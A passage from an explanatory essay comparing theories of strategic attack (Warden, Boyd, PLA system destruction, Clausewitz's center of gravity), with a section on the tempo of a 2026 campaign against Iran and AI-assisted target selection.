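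Szafranski complains that nuclear planners had the idea first. He points out that their target list sorted Soviet targets into leadership, nuclear forces, other military forces and the economy, much as Warden sorted his into rings. He also treats parallel attack as a new name for what J. C. Wylie, a naval officer, called a cumulative strategy in 1951, in which many small actions pile up until their total becomes critical. Wylie distinguished this from a sequential strategy, in which each step depends on the one before.

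An old idea can still work, and Szafranski grants that governments can use conventional weapons much more freely than nuclear ones. Wylie's cumulative strategy also differs from Warden's in pace. Small losses can add up slowly if the enemy cannot replace them, as with the two strikes a day against a system with few repair crews. Warden wanted speed because he expected the enemy to replace its losses if it had time.

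The nuclear precedent raises a concern about cost. Szafranski wrote that the United States spent trillions of dollars over decades to be able to carry out its nuclear plan, and he thought a conventional version might require a similar investment against any but small, weak states. He illustrated the point with an outline of Iraq laid over a map of China. Warden, however, thought Iraq was perhaps the best-prepared country in the world for an attack, because it had spent heavily on protection and spare capacity, and he concluded that what worked there would probably work elsewhere. If every state really has only a few hundred vital targets, its area matters little, but Warden gives no count for a country the size of China.

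An enemy that has studied the 1991 Gulf War can also make its targets harder to attack. Szafranski pointed out that a thousand scattered laptops are harder to target than one mainframe computer. Satellite dishes were shrinking from several meters across to half a meter. Other equipment has both civilian and military uses, such as fermentation tanks that can brew beer or produce biological weapons, so an attacker who destroys it must accept the harm to civilians and the public reaction. If the defender in the example replaced its 100 nodes with 1,000 small ones, and the attacker still had to keep the same share out of action, the attacker would need more than 40 strikes a day instead of more than four.

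A country cannot easily split a large refinery into small, scattered sites, so Warden's organic essentials remain exposed. Communications and offices are much easier to scatter, so dispersal best protects the leadership ring, where Warden most wanted to strike.

Szafranski also expected a clever enemy to adapt during the attack. If its power stations came under heavy attack, it might switch off all its visible electricity, leaving the attacker unsure what the bombs had done. Deptula reports that some Iraqi managers did shut down their plants to avoid being bombed, and he counts this as a success because the coalition got the effect it wanted without risking any aircraft. He was right about the immediate effect, but a manager can switch an undamaged plant back on at any time, so the attacker has to maintain the threat to keep the power off.

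His last practical complaint was that American planners took too long to write the air tasking order, which assigned aircraft to targets. Its description of the enemy was out of date by the time the pilots took off, so even a campaign that struck many targets at once could lag behind events. In 1995 this delay seriously limited how well planners could keep up a parallel attack after the first, carefully prepared day.

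### The tempo of the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 at a much faster pace than the 1991 campaign. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening at a press briefing two days later, which Iran Watch transcribed in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Cyber and space units acted first, to stop Iran from seeing, communicating and responding. More than 100 aircraft then launched in what he called "a single, synchronized wave". American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, concentrating on command and control, naval forces, missile sites and intelligence facilities. The joint attack also killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day.

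Israel hit more than 500 additional targets that day with 200 aircraft, according to Israeli military figures in Breaking Defense. It had opened an earlier campaign against Iran in June 2025 with about the same number of aircraft and hit just over 100 targets, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). That figure covers only the initial attacks, not a full day.

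Later American totals show how the pace developed. Phillips (2026), in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, reports the count by Central Command (CENTCOM) after three days. CENTCOM's fact sheets give totals after 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026), 29 days (*The First 29 Days*, 2026) and 38 days (the sheet of 6 April). The daily averages below are calculated from these rounded totals.

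| Time since the start | Total US targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 72 hours | More than 1,700 | About 350 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 430 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

On the first day, the two countries struck several times as many targets as Warden thought a state's survival depended on. The comparison is loose, because "target" can mean very different things. Israel dropped more than 1,200 munitions that day, according to JNS's *Israeli jets dropped 1200 plus munitions on first day of war* (2026). That is two or three for each target Israel reported, while Warden expected a vital target to need about ten. Many of the targets in 2026 were probably smaller than the power stations and headquarters he had in mind.

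Caine reported on 4 March that Iran was firing 86 percent fewer ballistic missiles than on the first day and 73 percent fewer attack drones than in the opening days, according to Iran Watch's transcript of the briefing. An advocate of parallel attack would predict such a drop, although Iran may also have been saving missiles for later.

The strikes did not cause lasting paralysis. Almost nine months later, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The American strike rate had fallen by more than three-quarters within six weeks, so Iran may have begun to recover faster than the attackers could do damage. Nobody has published the repair rates that would settle this.

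O'Connor reports another limit, which the invented example leaves out. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios. The attacker in the example knows all 100 nodes and sees each one return to service, whereas the United States ran short of known targets while Iran could still fight. Either the remaining targets were hidden or Iran's ability to keep fighting did not depend on the ones on the list, and more aircraft would solve neither problem.

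### What AI contributed to target selection

American forces used AI to find and rank targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, says that the central tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that does this by combining intelligence from many sources. Claude, Anthropic's language model, added a layer of reasoning inside Maven. Cooper said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. If so, it removed much of the delay that Szafranski complained about.

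AI's contribution to the opening tempo is harder to determine. The Washington Post, quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), partly credited AI for the first day's 1,000 targets. But Caine told reporters that the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets, and that hundreds of the targets struck were planned in advance. AI should help more later in a campaign, as planners use up the prepared targets and have to find new ones quickly, yet the American strike rate fell during that period.

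Faster planning can still rely on outdated information. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that several news organizations cited American officials who confirmed US involvement, and that the reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. If those reports are right, the attackers relied on records that no longer matched the site, which is the failure Szafranski feared from slow planning.

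Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, sees a further problem in how commanders use these systems, which is mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. The software does not address whether striking more targets faster will win the war, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused the two.

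## The case for cutting links instead of striking hubs

An attacker can destroy every target on a list and still face an enemy whose surviving parts work together. John Boyd, a fighter pilot, thought an enemy's strength came from the connections between its parts, and he wanted to attack their ability to work together. Like Warden, he treated the enemy as a system and hoped to paralyze it, but he did not rank its parts. He never wrote a book but explained his ideas in briefings that grew to 15 hours. Air University Press published the slides after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018).

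### Getting inside the enemy's decisions

Boyd's theory grew out of air combat in the Korean War. According to Fadok, the Soviet-built MiG-15 was in many respects the better aircraft, but the American F-86 had hydraulic controls that let its pilot switch maneuvers faster. By the time a MiG pilot responded to a turn, the F-86 had already started another maneuver. American pilots shot down about ten MiGs for every F-86 they lost, which Fadok attributes partly to this agility.

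After retiring in 1975, Boyd extended the idea to armies and governments. He held that everyone in a conflict repeats four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Soldiers call this cycle the OODA loop. To orient is to work out what the observations mean. Boyd thought this was the most important step, because people interpret events through their culture and past experience, which can mislead them. A general who expects an attack from the north may read every report as a sign of one.

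Suppose a defending headquarters needs six hours to notice a change, make sense of it and move its troops. If the attacker changes direction every eight hours, the defender's response fits the situation for two hours out of each eight. If the attacker changes direction every four hours, every response comes two hours too late. The attacker can also use false reports to slow the defender down. If these stretch the six hours to nine, the response comes an hour too late even when the attacker changes direction only every eight hours.

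Boyd considers paralysis an extreme form of disorientation, which he defines as a mismatch between the events people observe or expect and the events they must react to. Extreme or violent change over a short time can turn disorientation into shock, which leaves people unable to respond. Fadok explains that an attacker produces this effect by mixing real threats that look ambiguous with harmless events that look important, so the enemy cannot tell which ones matter.

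### Breaking the bonds between the parts

An army with a confused commander may still fight well if its units trust and help one another. Boyd therefore wanted to create "non-cooperative centers of gravity", strong points that still exist but no longer support each other. The connections between strong points can be physical, such as roads and radio, mental, such as a shared understanding of what is happening, or moral, such as trust that the next unit will hold its ground.

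Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, writes that Warden wanted to strike many nodes at once and Boyd wanted to strike the connections between them. This is right about emphasis but slightly overstates the difference, because in Boyd's theory a headquarters can be worth bombing for what it connects. Boyd lists "connections, centers, and activities" as targets, and he quotes with approval an Israeli general who wanted to hit the enemy's administrative centers as well as its supply lines.

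Price adds two practical arguments for attacking links. Enemies usually guard their most valuable centers, so the links may be easier to reach. If an enemy has too many channels to cut, an attacker can instead corrupt the messages with false information.

Boyd's clearest examples of an attack on moral bonds come from guerrilla war. Guerrillas draw attention to a government's corruption and provoke it into harsh reprisals, so that people stop trusting it. Meanwhile, they share the people's hardships and offer themselves as an alternative. Boyd advised such a government to punish corruption and deal with the grievances. If it could not do that, he added, "you might consider changing sides!" Bombing would do little to restore people's trust in the government.

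### Where Boyd and Warden differ

| Question | Warden | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| What should an attacker strike? | Vital parts, starting with the leadership | Whatever allows the parts to work together |
| What is paralysis? | The system lacks the physical means to act | People cannot make sense of events or trust each other enough to act together |
| How does time matter? | The attacker strikes everything before the enemy can respond | The attacker keeps changing the situation faster than the enemy can understand it |
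| What should a theory provide? | A method for choosing targets | Practice in thinking under uncertainty |

Warden suggested cutting off Patton's information or his Third Army's fuel. An attacker who followed Boyd might instead leave him both and feed him convincing false reports, so that he sent fuel toward a threat that did not exist. After a few such mistakes, his division commanders might begin to doubt his orders, and the army would no longer act as a whole even though it still had its fuel and headquarters.

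The theories also suggest different ways to treat an enemy leader. Boyd advises exploiting an enemy's internal frictions and obsessions, rather than destroying them, when they make it harder for the enemy to cope. A ruler who misreads events and distrusts his generals may therefore be more useful to the attacker alive and in charge.

Warden and Boyd also expect the war to end differently. Warden wants the enemy's leader to make a concession that everyone else will obey. Boyd expects the attacker to split the enemy into isolated groups, then absorb them or mop them up. This usually takes ground troops, so his theory gives less support to the hope that aircraft can win a war alone.

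Fadok reports that Boyd refused to recommend any single approach because an opponent could learn to predict it. Boyd wanted officers to study many theories and combine parts as the situation required. Boyd's biographer, Grant Hammond, told Fadok, "Boyd knows certainty doesn't exist; Warden wants it to." A planner who must produce a target list by next week will still get more help from Warden.

Boyd's admirers see the lack of a target list as an advantage. Slightly East of New's *Centers of gravity do they still matter* (2014), a post on a blog about Boyd's ideas, points out that an attacker using his method does not have to guess in advance where the center of gravity is. If the attacker keeps the enemy confused, the enemy's cohesion will fail "at some point". But an attacker also needs to know when the method is not working, and Boyd's theory sets no deadline.

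### Substitutes and networks

In 1993, Air Force major Jason Barlow proposed another way to study connections, dividing a country into what he called national elements of value. According to Fadok, Barlow stressed that these elements depend on one another and can compensate for one another's losses. A planner therefore has to ask how far one element can stand in for another.

For example, suppose a country moves 100 loads of goods a day, 70 by rail and 30 by road, and its roads can carry up to 60. An attack stops the railways. If trucks use all of the roads' capacity, the country loses 40 loads a day, fewer than the 70 the railways carried. But if the trucks' fuel normally comes by rail and the shortage leaves them able to move only 20 loads, the country loses 80. Although the damage to the railways is the same in both cases, the loss depends on whether the trucks rely on rail for fuel, which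 a list of the country's parts would not show.

Barlow's idea supports Boyd because the relations between elements decide what an attack achieves. It also supports Warden's parallel attack, since an attacker may have to hit an element and its substitute at the same time.

Writing in 1995, Fadok expected many organizations to replace hierarchies with networks whose members cooperate directly. He thought this change would make attacks on the communication links between members more important and attacks on the leadership less so.

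A simple count supports only half of this prediction. If ten units can communicate only through a headquarters, destroying it cuts all ten off from each other. If the ten units can all contact each other directly, they have 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 links, and destroying one unit leaves the other nine fully connected, so striking hubs is less effective against such a network. But an attacker would have to cut nine links to isolate one unit, and 5 × 5 = 25 to split the network into two groups of five.

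Cutting links one at a time is therefore a poor way to attack a dense network. Attacking links becomes attractive only if one action can damage many of them, as when every unit relies on the same relay or a deception makes all the units doubt each other's reports. Against a decentralized enemy, Boyd's case depends more on undermining trust between units than on physically cutting their communications.

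### The Chinese military's version

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) developed a related theory after watching American wars. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a study for the research organization RAND, reconstructs the theory from Chinese military books, journals and newspapers. The PLA describes modern war as "systems confrontation," in which each side fights as a connected "operational system" instead of a collection of separate units. Its theory of how to win, "system destruction warfare," is to paralyze the enemy's system so that the enemy loses both the will and the ability to resist.

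Engstrom traces these ideas to the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War. Chinese writers noticed that Yugoslavia lost although much of its army survived, and concluded that a country could win without annihilating the enemy's forces. Warden had drawn much the same lesson from Iraq.

Most of the Chinese sources that Engstrom read divide an operational system into five parts:

- **Command** directs the force.
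- **Firepower strike** carries out physical attacks.
- **Information confrontation** attacks the enemy's information and defends one's own.
- **Reconnaissance intelligence** finds out what is happening.
- **Support** provides supplies, equipment and other services.

The resemblance to the five rings is partly superficial. Warden's rings cover a whole country, including its people and economy, while the PLA's list describes a military force that commanders assemble for a particular campaign. The closer parallel is Warden's use of the rings to analyze the Iraqi army in Kuwait.

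The PLA targets both hubs and links. According to Engstrom, its writers give the highest priority to disrupting the flow of information. They also want to disable essential capabilities such as command and reconnaissance, damage the networks that provide them, and upset the timing of the enemy's efforts to find targets, attack them and assess the results. Disrupting information and timing is close to Boyd's approach, while disabling capabilities and networks is closer to Warden's. Chinese authors express the value of connection as 1 + 1 > 2, because parts achieve more together than separately. If one part is seriously damaged, the result can be 1 + 1 < 2.

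American descriptions of the theory have changed little since then, but they differ on what should follow paralysis. Freese (2025), in *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, lists the same five systems and expects the PLA to attack command first. He writes that it could then surround and annihilate the units it had cut off, so in his account paralysis is a step toward destroying an army. He also defines key nodes as connection points, which hardly separates hubs from links. According to OODA Loop's *What You Should Know About China's Destruction Warfare Doctrine*, a US Joint Staff report names both, describing Chinese attacks on the "linkages and nodes" that hold a force together.

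Wuthnow's *PLA Systems Attack*, a set of National Defense University slides, still presents system destruction as the PLA's theory of victory. He adds that the theory assumes China's own system keeps working. Warden's diagram shows only the enemy, whereas in the Chinese theory each side tries to paralyze the other, and the winner may simply be the side whose system fails later.

The Chinese theory is weak evidence that attacking systems works. It is based on other countries' wars, and Engstrom found that many of the capabilities it describes did not yet exist. But it does show that Warden's and Boyd's ideas can fit into one plan.

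### Slowing the war down

The main objection to Boyd is that an opponent may refuse to fight at a fast pace. Fadok compares this to basketball, where a team that relies on quick attacks can lose to a slower one that holds the ball, especially if the fast team's fans have no patience for a slow game. The problem is worse in war because there is no time limit.

Fadok's main example is Mao Zedong's strategy against Japan. In lectures in May and June 1938, Mao rejected both surrender and the hope of a quick victory. Japan was stronger at the time, but it was a small country with little foreign support, while China was large and could expect more help. Mao concluded that China would win a long war if it could survive the early years. He wanted Chinese forces to move quickly in individual battles but avoid a decisive outcome in the war as a whole.

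In the earlier example, the attacker benefits because the defender keeps sending troops to the wrong place. A defender who withdraws and waits makes fewer of these mistakes, so the attacker gains less from being faster. Fadok credits Mao's strategy with success against Japan and later in Vietnam. Other countries did much to defeat Japan, so that case shows that delay can prevent a stronger enemy from winning, but not that delay alone can defeat it.

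Boyd's slides list 12 successful guerrilla wars, including China from 1927 to 1949 and South Vietnam, and five failures. He explained the successes partly by the speed and stealth of small bands. A guerrilla force can act faster than its enemy in every raid even when the war lasts for decades. Price accepts that an insurgent may keep the initiative at a slower pace, and he warns against reducing Boyd's theory to speed.

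This defense works, but it makes the theory less definite. If both haste and delay can count as good uses of time, speed no longer predicts who will win. Boyd's claim about bonds remains. A long war strains the attacker's ties with its public and its allies, so a defender who drags the war out is also attacking links. On this reading, Mao's strategy supports the view that the side that stays together longer wins, rather than the faster side.

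### How to test links against hubs

The best evidence for cutting links would be an enemy whose leaders, headquarters and supplies survived but whose units stopped helping one another after losing contact or trust. Units with fuel and ammunition might ignore a neighbor's call for help, or refuse genuine orders because they suspected a trick. Forces that lost their leaders but could still communicate would also support Boyd's case if they kept fighting as a coordinated whole, and Warden's if they collapsed.

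Real campaigns rarely separate striking hubs from cutting links, because destroying a headquarters also cuts every link that runs through it. The opening attack on Iran in 2026 aimed at both leaders and communications. Iran kept fighting, but to learn from that which mattered more, analysts would need to know whether Iranian units were still coordinating their attacks or each fighting alone.

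## The case that a center of gravity holds an enemy together

Boyd's admirers liked his method partly because it doesn't require guessing where an enemy's center of gravity is. Carl von Clausewitz, who brought the term into the study of war, thought judging where it lies was one of a strategist's main tasks. Clausewitz's idea also complicates the choice between hubs and links, because on one reading a center of gravity is a hub that matters only because it holds other parts together.

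### What Clausewitz wrote

Clausewitz fought in the Napoleonic Wars and directed the Prussian war college from 1818 to 1830. In *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity*, the American officer and historian Antulio Echevarria says he thinks Clausewitz took the idea of a center of gravity from lectures by Paul Erman, a physicist who taught at the college. Clausewitz explains the idea in *On War*, which he left unfinished at his death, mainly in Book Six, on defense, and Book Eight, on war plans.

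In physics, an object's center of gravity is the point around which its weight balances. Suppose a light pole four feet long has 30 pounds at one end and 10 pounds at the other. It balances one foot from the heavier weight, because 30 × 1 = 10 × 3. Moving 10 pounds to the lighter end shifts the balance point to the middle.

In Book Six, Clausewitz compares armies with physical objects. He writes that the center of gravity is always where the mass is most concentrated, that a blow there has the greatest effect, and that the attacker's own center of gravity strikes the most effective blow. He therefore describes a major battle as a collision between two centers of gravity.

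He adds that the comparison works only where the enemy's forces have a certain unity, so that what happens to one part affects the others. The two weights respond together only because the pole joins them. Without the pole, anyone could still calculate a point between them, but a blow at that point would hit empty air.

Book Eight extends the idea beyond armies. Clausewitz tells planners to consider the conditions of both states and work out what the enemy as a whole depends on, then direct all their force against it. His examples vary with the kind of enemy:

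- For commanders such as Alexander the Great and Frederick the Great, it was their army.
- In a state divided by factions, it is usually the capital.
- For a small state that relies on a stronger one, it is the protector's army.
- In an alliance, it is the interest that the allies share.
- In a popular uprising, it is the main leaders and public opinion.

These are rules of thumb, and Clausewitz knew that the circumstances of a particular war could make them wrong. Strange and Iron (2004), in *Center of Gravity*, quote his remarks on capital cities. He thought that capturing Paris in 1792 would almost certainly have ended the war against revolutionary France for the time being. In 1814, capturing the city would not have been enough if Napoleon had still had a sizeable army. In 1805, the French held Vienna and two-thirds of Austria, but peace came only after they beat the Russian army at Austerlitz.

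Clausewitz advised planners to trace the enemy's power to as few centers as possible, ideally one, and to attack them quickly in as few major actions as possible. If the enemy loses its balance, the attacker should keep striking to prevent it from recovering.

Clausewitz's analysis of Napoleon's campaign in February 1814 shows what he meant by a center of gravity. Napoleon faced a Prussian army under Gebhard von Blücher and a larger Austrian army under Karl von Schwarzenberg. He beat each in turn without destroying either, and within about a month they had defeated him. Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher, because Blücher's enterprising spirit pulled the other forces along with him. He believed the Austrians would have withdrawn too if Blücher's army had collapsed.

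### A focal point or a main strength

Echevarria uses the example of Blücher to argue that a center of gravity is a focal point that holds a combatant together and gives its forces direction. He thinks it is neither a strength nor a weakness. A soldier's strengths may include his muscles, brains and weapons, but he needs his balance to use any of them. An opponent who knocks him over makes those strengths useless for the moment without destroying them.

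This reading makes Clausewitz's condition essential, because if the enemy's parts do not depend on one another, no single blow can bring them all down. Planners who name a center anyway have only identified an important capability. Echevarria also argues that Clausewitz meant the idea for wars in which the attacker wants to defeat the enemy completely.

Echevarria blames much of the confusion on the standard English translation, published by Michael Howard and Peter Paret in 1976. It has Clausewitz telling planners to trace the enemy's strength to the fewest possible "sources", but the German word for source, *Quelle*, does not appear in that passage. Echevarria's translation is to trace the weight of the enemy's power to as few centers of gravity as possible. The difference affects what planners look for. Planners searching for the source of an army's strength might choose a tank factory,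 while those searching for what holds the army together might choose its commander.

Strange, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, and Iron, a British colonel, blame the same translation but reach a different conclusion. They point out that "hub of all power and movement" is Howard and Paret's wording. Clausewitz wrote "a center of power and movement", which they take to mean the main body of the enemy's forces. They conclude that a center of gravity is the enemy's main strength and must be able to strike blows. Cohesion and shared interests cannot strike blows, so in their view these only help determine which army becomes the center. Strange and Iron also recognize moral centers, such as leaders, ruling elites or determined populations, whose will to fight drives the physical forces.

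Strange and Iron's reading fits Book Six of *On War* better, with its masses and collisions, while Echevarria's fits Book Eight better. There Clausewitz locates an alliance's center of gravity in its shared interest, which has no mass and cannot strike a blow. Strange and Iron respond by asking who decides what that interest is. This is a sensible question for a planner, but it replaces Clausewitz's answer with a different one.

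In *Attacking Russia's Center of Gravity*, Echevarria (2026) now accepts that *On War* is inconsistent. He finds two competing definitions of the center of gravity in it and argues that in Book Six Clausewitz confused the center of gravity with a concentration of mass. A pole with nearly all its mass at the ends shows the difference, because it balances on a bare stretch in between. Echevarria's military example is Waterloo in 1815. France's center of gravity was Napoleon, who had rallied some 200,000 troops within weeks of returning from exile. Its mass was the Old Guard, his elite infantry, as it gathered for the final assault. When the assault failed, Napoleon left for Paris to try to save his regime, and the Guard stayed behind to cover his retreat.

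If *On War* contains two definitions, further study of the German text will not settle which one planners should use. The focal-point definition explains why damage to one part of an enemy should spread to the rest, but it can be hard to tell what holds an enemy together from what its members merely have in common. In 2003, Echevarria argued that al-Qaeda's center of gravity was its members' hatred of apostasy, rather than Osama bin Laden. He also warned that success against the group in Afghanistan might not bring down its cells in Europe or Singapore. Each cell can keep its hatred after the others are gone, so shared hatred alone does not show that the cells depend on one another.

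### How American doctrine changed the idea

According to The Forge (2023), an Australian military education site, the US Army took up the idea after the Vietnam War, when it wanted concepts that would prevent another defeat and the new translation had revived interest in Clausewitz. The Army's 1986 field manual described a center of gravity as a source of strength or balance. Its definition, as quoted in The Forge, includes the "characteristic, capability, or locality" that gives a force its freedom of action. Planners could now apply the term to a place or a quality as well as to an army or a leader. Echevarria reports that the manual also listed terrain, boundaries between army groups and supply routes. William Lind, who wrote about military doctrine, complained that this definition covered anything worth attacking.

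The other services each preferred a definition that suited the way they fought. The Marine Corps, a fairly small force that likes to attack weak points, at first equated centers of gravity with key vulnerabilities. By 1997 it instead defined them as important sources of strength and treated vulnerabilities as a separate but related idea. The Navy insisted in 1994 that an enemy could have only one center of gravity, which the enemy needed to keep fighting but which might not itself be strong.

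Warden looked for the point where an attack is most likely to be decisive, and he found such points at several levels in every enemy. Echevarria thinks Warden found so many that he reduced the concept to absurdity. Clausewitz did allow for more than one center, but he wanted planners to trace them back to as few as possible. If a state has several hundred vital targets, the whole state cannot depend on each of them in Clausewitz's sense. Warden's innermost ring, leadership, is closer to Clausewitz's idea because Warden thought leaders could change everything else.

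The Joint Staff, which writes doctrine for all the services, tried to combine their views. Its 1995 definition covered the characteristics, capabilities or locations from which a force derives its freedom of action, physical strength or will to fight. Strange and Iron noticed that this excluded military forces, although the official examples included them. By 2011 the definition had become a "source of power" that gives a combatant moral or physical strength, freedom to act or the will to act. Echevarria (2012), in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, objects to the word "source" but thinks the new definition at least separated centers of gravity from other targets. One such target is the decisive point, a place, event or function that gives a commander a marked advantage if he acts on it. War on the Rocks describes these points as stepping stones toward the center.

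The Joint Staff kept this definition in the 2020 edition of its planning manual, which American writers were still citing in 2026. The manual also listed twelve characteristics of a center of gravity. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?*, these include that it exists at each level of warfare and can shift over time. The definition is now broad enough to fit nearly every earlier view, but it gives planners little help in choosing between two possible centers of gravity.

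### Joe Strange's chain

In 1996, Strange proposed a way to connect an enemy's strengths with its weaknesses. Echevarria explains it as a chain with four parts, which Patton's Third Army can illustrate from the German point of view:

1. **Center of gravity:** Third Army, the force that threatens the Germans.
2. **Critical capability:** what makes it dangerous, in this case a rapid advance.
3. **Critical requirement:** what it needs in order to do this, such as fuel.
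4. **Critical vulnerability:** a requirement that the attacker can get at, such as fuel convoys with too few guards.

The attacker works back up the chain. Losing the convoys leaves the army short of fuel, which stops its advance and makes it less of a threat. The Marines could still prefer to attack weak points while the Army kept its focus on strength.

Warden would have chosen the same convoys if he could not cut off Patton's information. Unlike the rings, the chain requires planners to explain how each target relates to the enemy's task. If Patton's job had been to hold a city, rapid movement would have mattered less, and the convoys might no longer have been targets, even though fuel would still belong in Warden's second ring.

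According to the Marine Corps Gazette's *Forging the Center of Gravity* (2020), military courses widely teach Strange's method, but planners often settle on a center without studying the adversary thoroughly, and many never revise it as a war or exercise develops. Strange had warned against this himself, writing with Iron that no analytical model could make up for an inaccurate assessment of the enemy.

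Echevarria objects that planners can use the chain without finding a center of gravity. In practice they usually start with the capabilities that would affect their mission, then look for requirements and vulnerabilities. In the Third Army example, the Germans could start with the rapid advance and still arrive at the convoys. Identifying a center of gravity first adds something only if the center is more than the thing that has a dangerous capability.

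### Iraq under three definitions

In 1991 American commanders defined a center of gravity differently and so identified different ones in Iraq. Echevarria reports that General Schwarzkopf named three: Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard and Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear facilities. General Horner's air planners identified twelve sets of targets, from the national leadership to railroads and ports, and treated each as a center of gravity.

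| Definition | What planners look for | Likely answer in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | Whatever holds the enemy together | Saddam Hussein |
| Main strength | The force that can strike the most effective blow | The Republican Guard |
| Critical points | Parts of the system that aircraft can usefully attack | Twelve sets of targets |

The Marine Corps' original definition might have led to a fourth answer, such as the supply lines to the Iraqi troops in Kuwait. The coalition had to use the same aircraft to attack all these targets, so the choice of definition could determine what it bombed first.

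Echevarria would reject the question. The coalition wanted to expel Iraq from Kuwait and reduce its offensive power, and searching for a point that would bring down the whole country did not suit these limited aims. He argues that planners could have started from the aims and worked out which Iraqi forces they had to defeat. Joe Purvis, who led a team of ground planners, later said that Central Command's staff had become more concerned with identifying the center than with deciding what to do about it.

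The coalition attacked all three kinds of target, so the outcome does not show which definition was best. Strange and Iron argue that the coalition freed Kuwait by defeating the Republican Guard, Iraq's operational center, while Saddam, a strategic and moral center, survived. Their account fits the result, but someone who preferred another definition could describe the same war just as easily.

Strange and Iron also show that an enemy's center of gravity can depend on its opponent, so a planner who studies only the enemy may misidentify it. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, planners again chose the Republican Guard because it was vital to the defense of Baghdad. In hindsight, Strange and Iron thought the Fedayeen, lightly armed irregulars, were briefly the greater worry because they held towns along the coalition's supply routes. Against the Kurds, who had less firepower, the Republican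 Guard would have been the stronger center of gravity.

### The case for dropping the concept

One objection is that the concept includes no method for finding a center of gravity, because Clausewitz left the choice to the commander's judgment. That may work for a gifted general, but an ordinary planning staff needs a way to settle disagreements. Echevarria quotes officers who complained that teams could argue for hours or days about the enemy's center of gravity until the "strongest personality" won.

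The concept can also become circular, so that no result could count against it. Suppose planners name the enemy's capital as its center and capture it. If the enemy collapses, they seem to have been right, but if it fights on, they can say the capital was never the real center.

To support the concept, a historical example would have to show that it led planners to a target they would otherwise have missed, and examples often fail to show this. Samal (2026), writing for an Indian military think tank, says the Allies won the Battle of the Atlantic after they identified and attacked the center of gravity of German naval power, which included the U-boats and the capabilities and requirements that made them effective. But in 1942 U-boats were sinking merchant ships at an alarming rate, and the Allies hardly needed a theory to know that they should attack them. Samal is also writing with hindsight,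 knowing who won.

Steed (2014), in *Strategy*, objects that Clausewitz never explained how destroying a center of gravity produces a political result. Steed, who taught strategy at the University of Exeter, was responding to the historian Lawrence Freedman, who had urged planners to stop looking for centers of gravity. Steed points to victories that did not bring strategic success, such as Hannibal's at Cannae and Napoleon's at Moscow. Moscow is a weak example against Clausewitz, who thought Napoleon's mistake there was to leave the Russian army intact. Cannae is a stronger one, because Hannibal destroyed a huge Roman army and Rome still refused to make peace.

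Mitchell argues that the center of gravity concept suited older wars but not modern ones. In Napoleon's time, short-range weapons and slow transport kept armies close together, so a planner could usually see which force mattered most. A modern military spreads its strength across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Mitchell thinks planners often fail to agree on a center, settle for one and then ignore it in their plans. He would let planners keep using Strange's capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities without having to name a center.

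Mitchell's history is a good argument against treating the center of gravity as a concentration of strength. It is a weaker argument against treating it as a focal point, because forces spread around the world may depend even more heavily on whatever connects them. His alternative also has a drawback. He suggests that planners could analyze each of four levels of planning in every domain, which makes 24 analyses for the six domains above. If each found five vulnerabilities, planners would have 120. Mitchell expects them to notice the links between these as they work, but he offers no rule for deciding which ones matter most.

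### Why planners keep it

That problem of choice is the best reason to keep the concept. Echevarria quotes Huba Wass de Czege, a retired American general, who said that looking for a center of gravity helps planners see that some vulnerabilities are "interesting but a waste of resources". For example, an air force might be able to destroy every bridge in a remote province, but a planner who asks what the enemy as a whole depends on would probably leave them alone. Even a rough answer can stop an attacker from spreading its effort too thinly.

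A weaker country may have a further reason to look for a center of gravity. In his 2026 article, Echevarria accepts that an attacker can win without finding one, by wearing down the enemy's forces and its will to fight. But this can take a long time, which is dangerous for a small state facing a large one, so the small state may have to look for a point where limited effort has a large effect. This explains why planners would want such a point, though it does not show that every enemy has one.

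Steed wants to repair the concept because he sees no working replacement. He would have planners explain what political result they expect from attacking a center, and he gives the Suez crisis of 1956 as a warning. Britain's main aim was to bring down Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser. One British plan was to land at Alexandria and advance on Cairo, but Britain and France instead used a plan to seize the canal. Asking how holding the canal would remove Nasser might have made it obvious that the plan didn't fit the aim. That question would be useful whether or not anyone called the canal a center of gravity.

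Western militaries have mostly kept the idea. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), issued in June, has an annex on centers of gravity, with separate criteria for selecting moral and physical ones. American planners have some freedom to ignore the concept, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page describes doctrine as official advice and puts the commander's judgment first.

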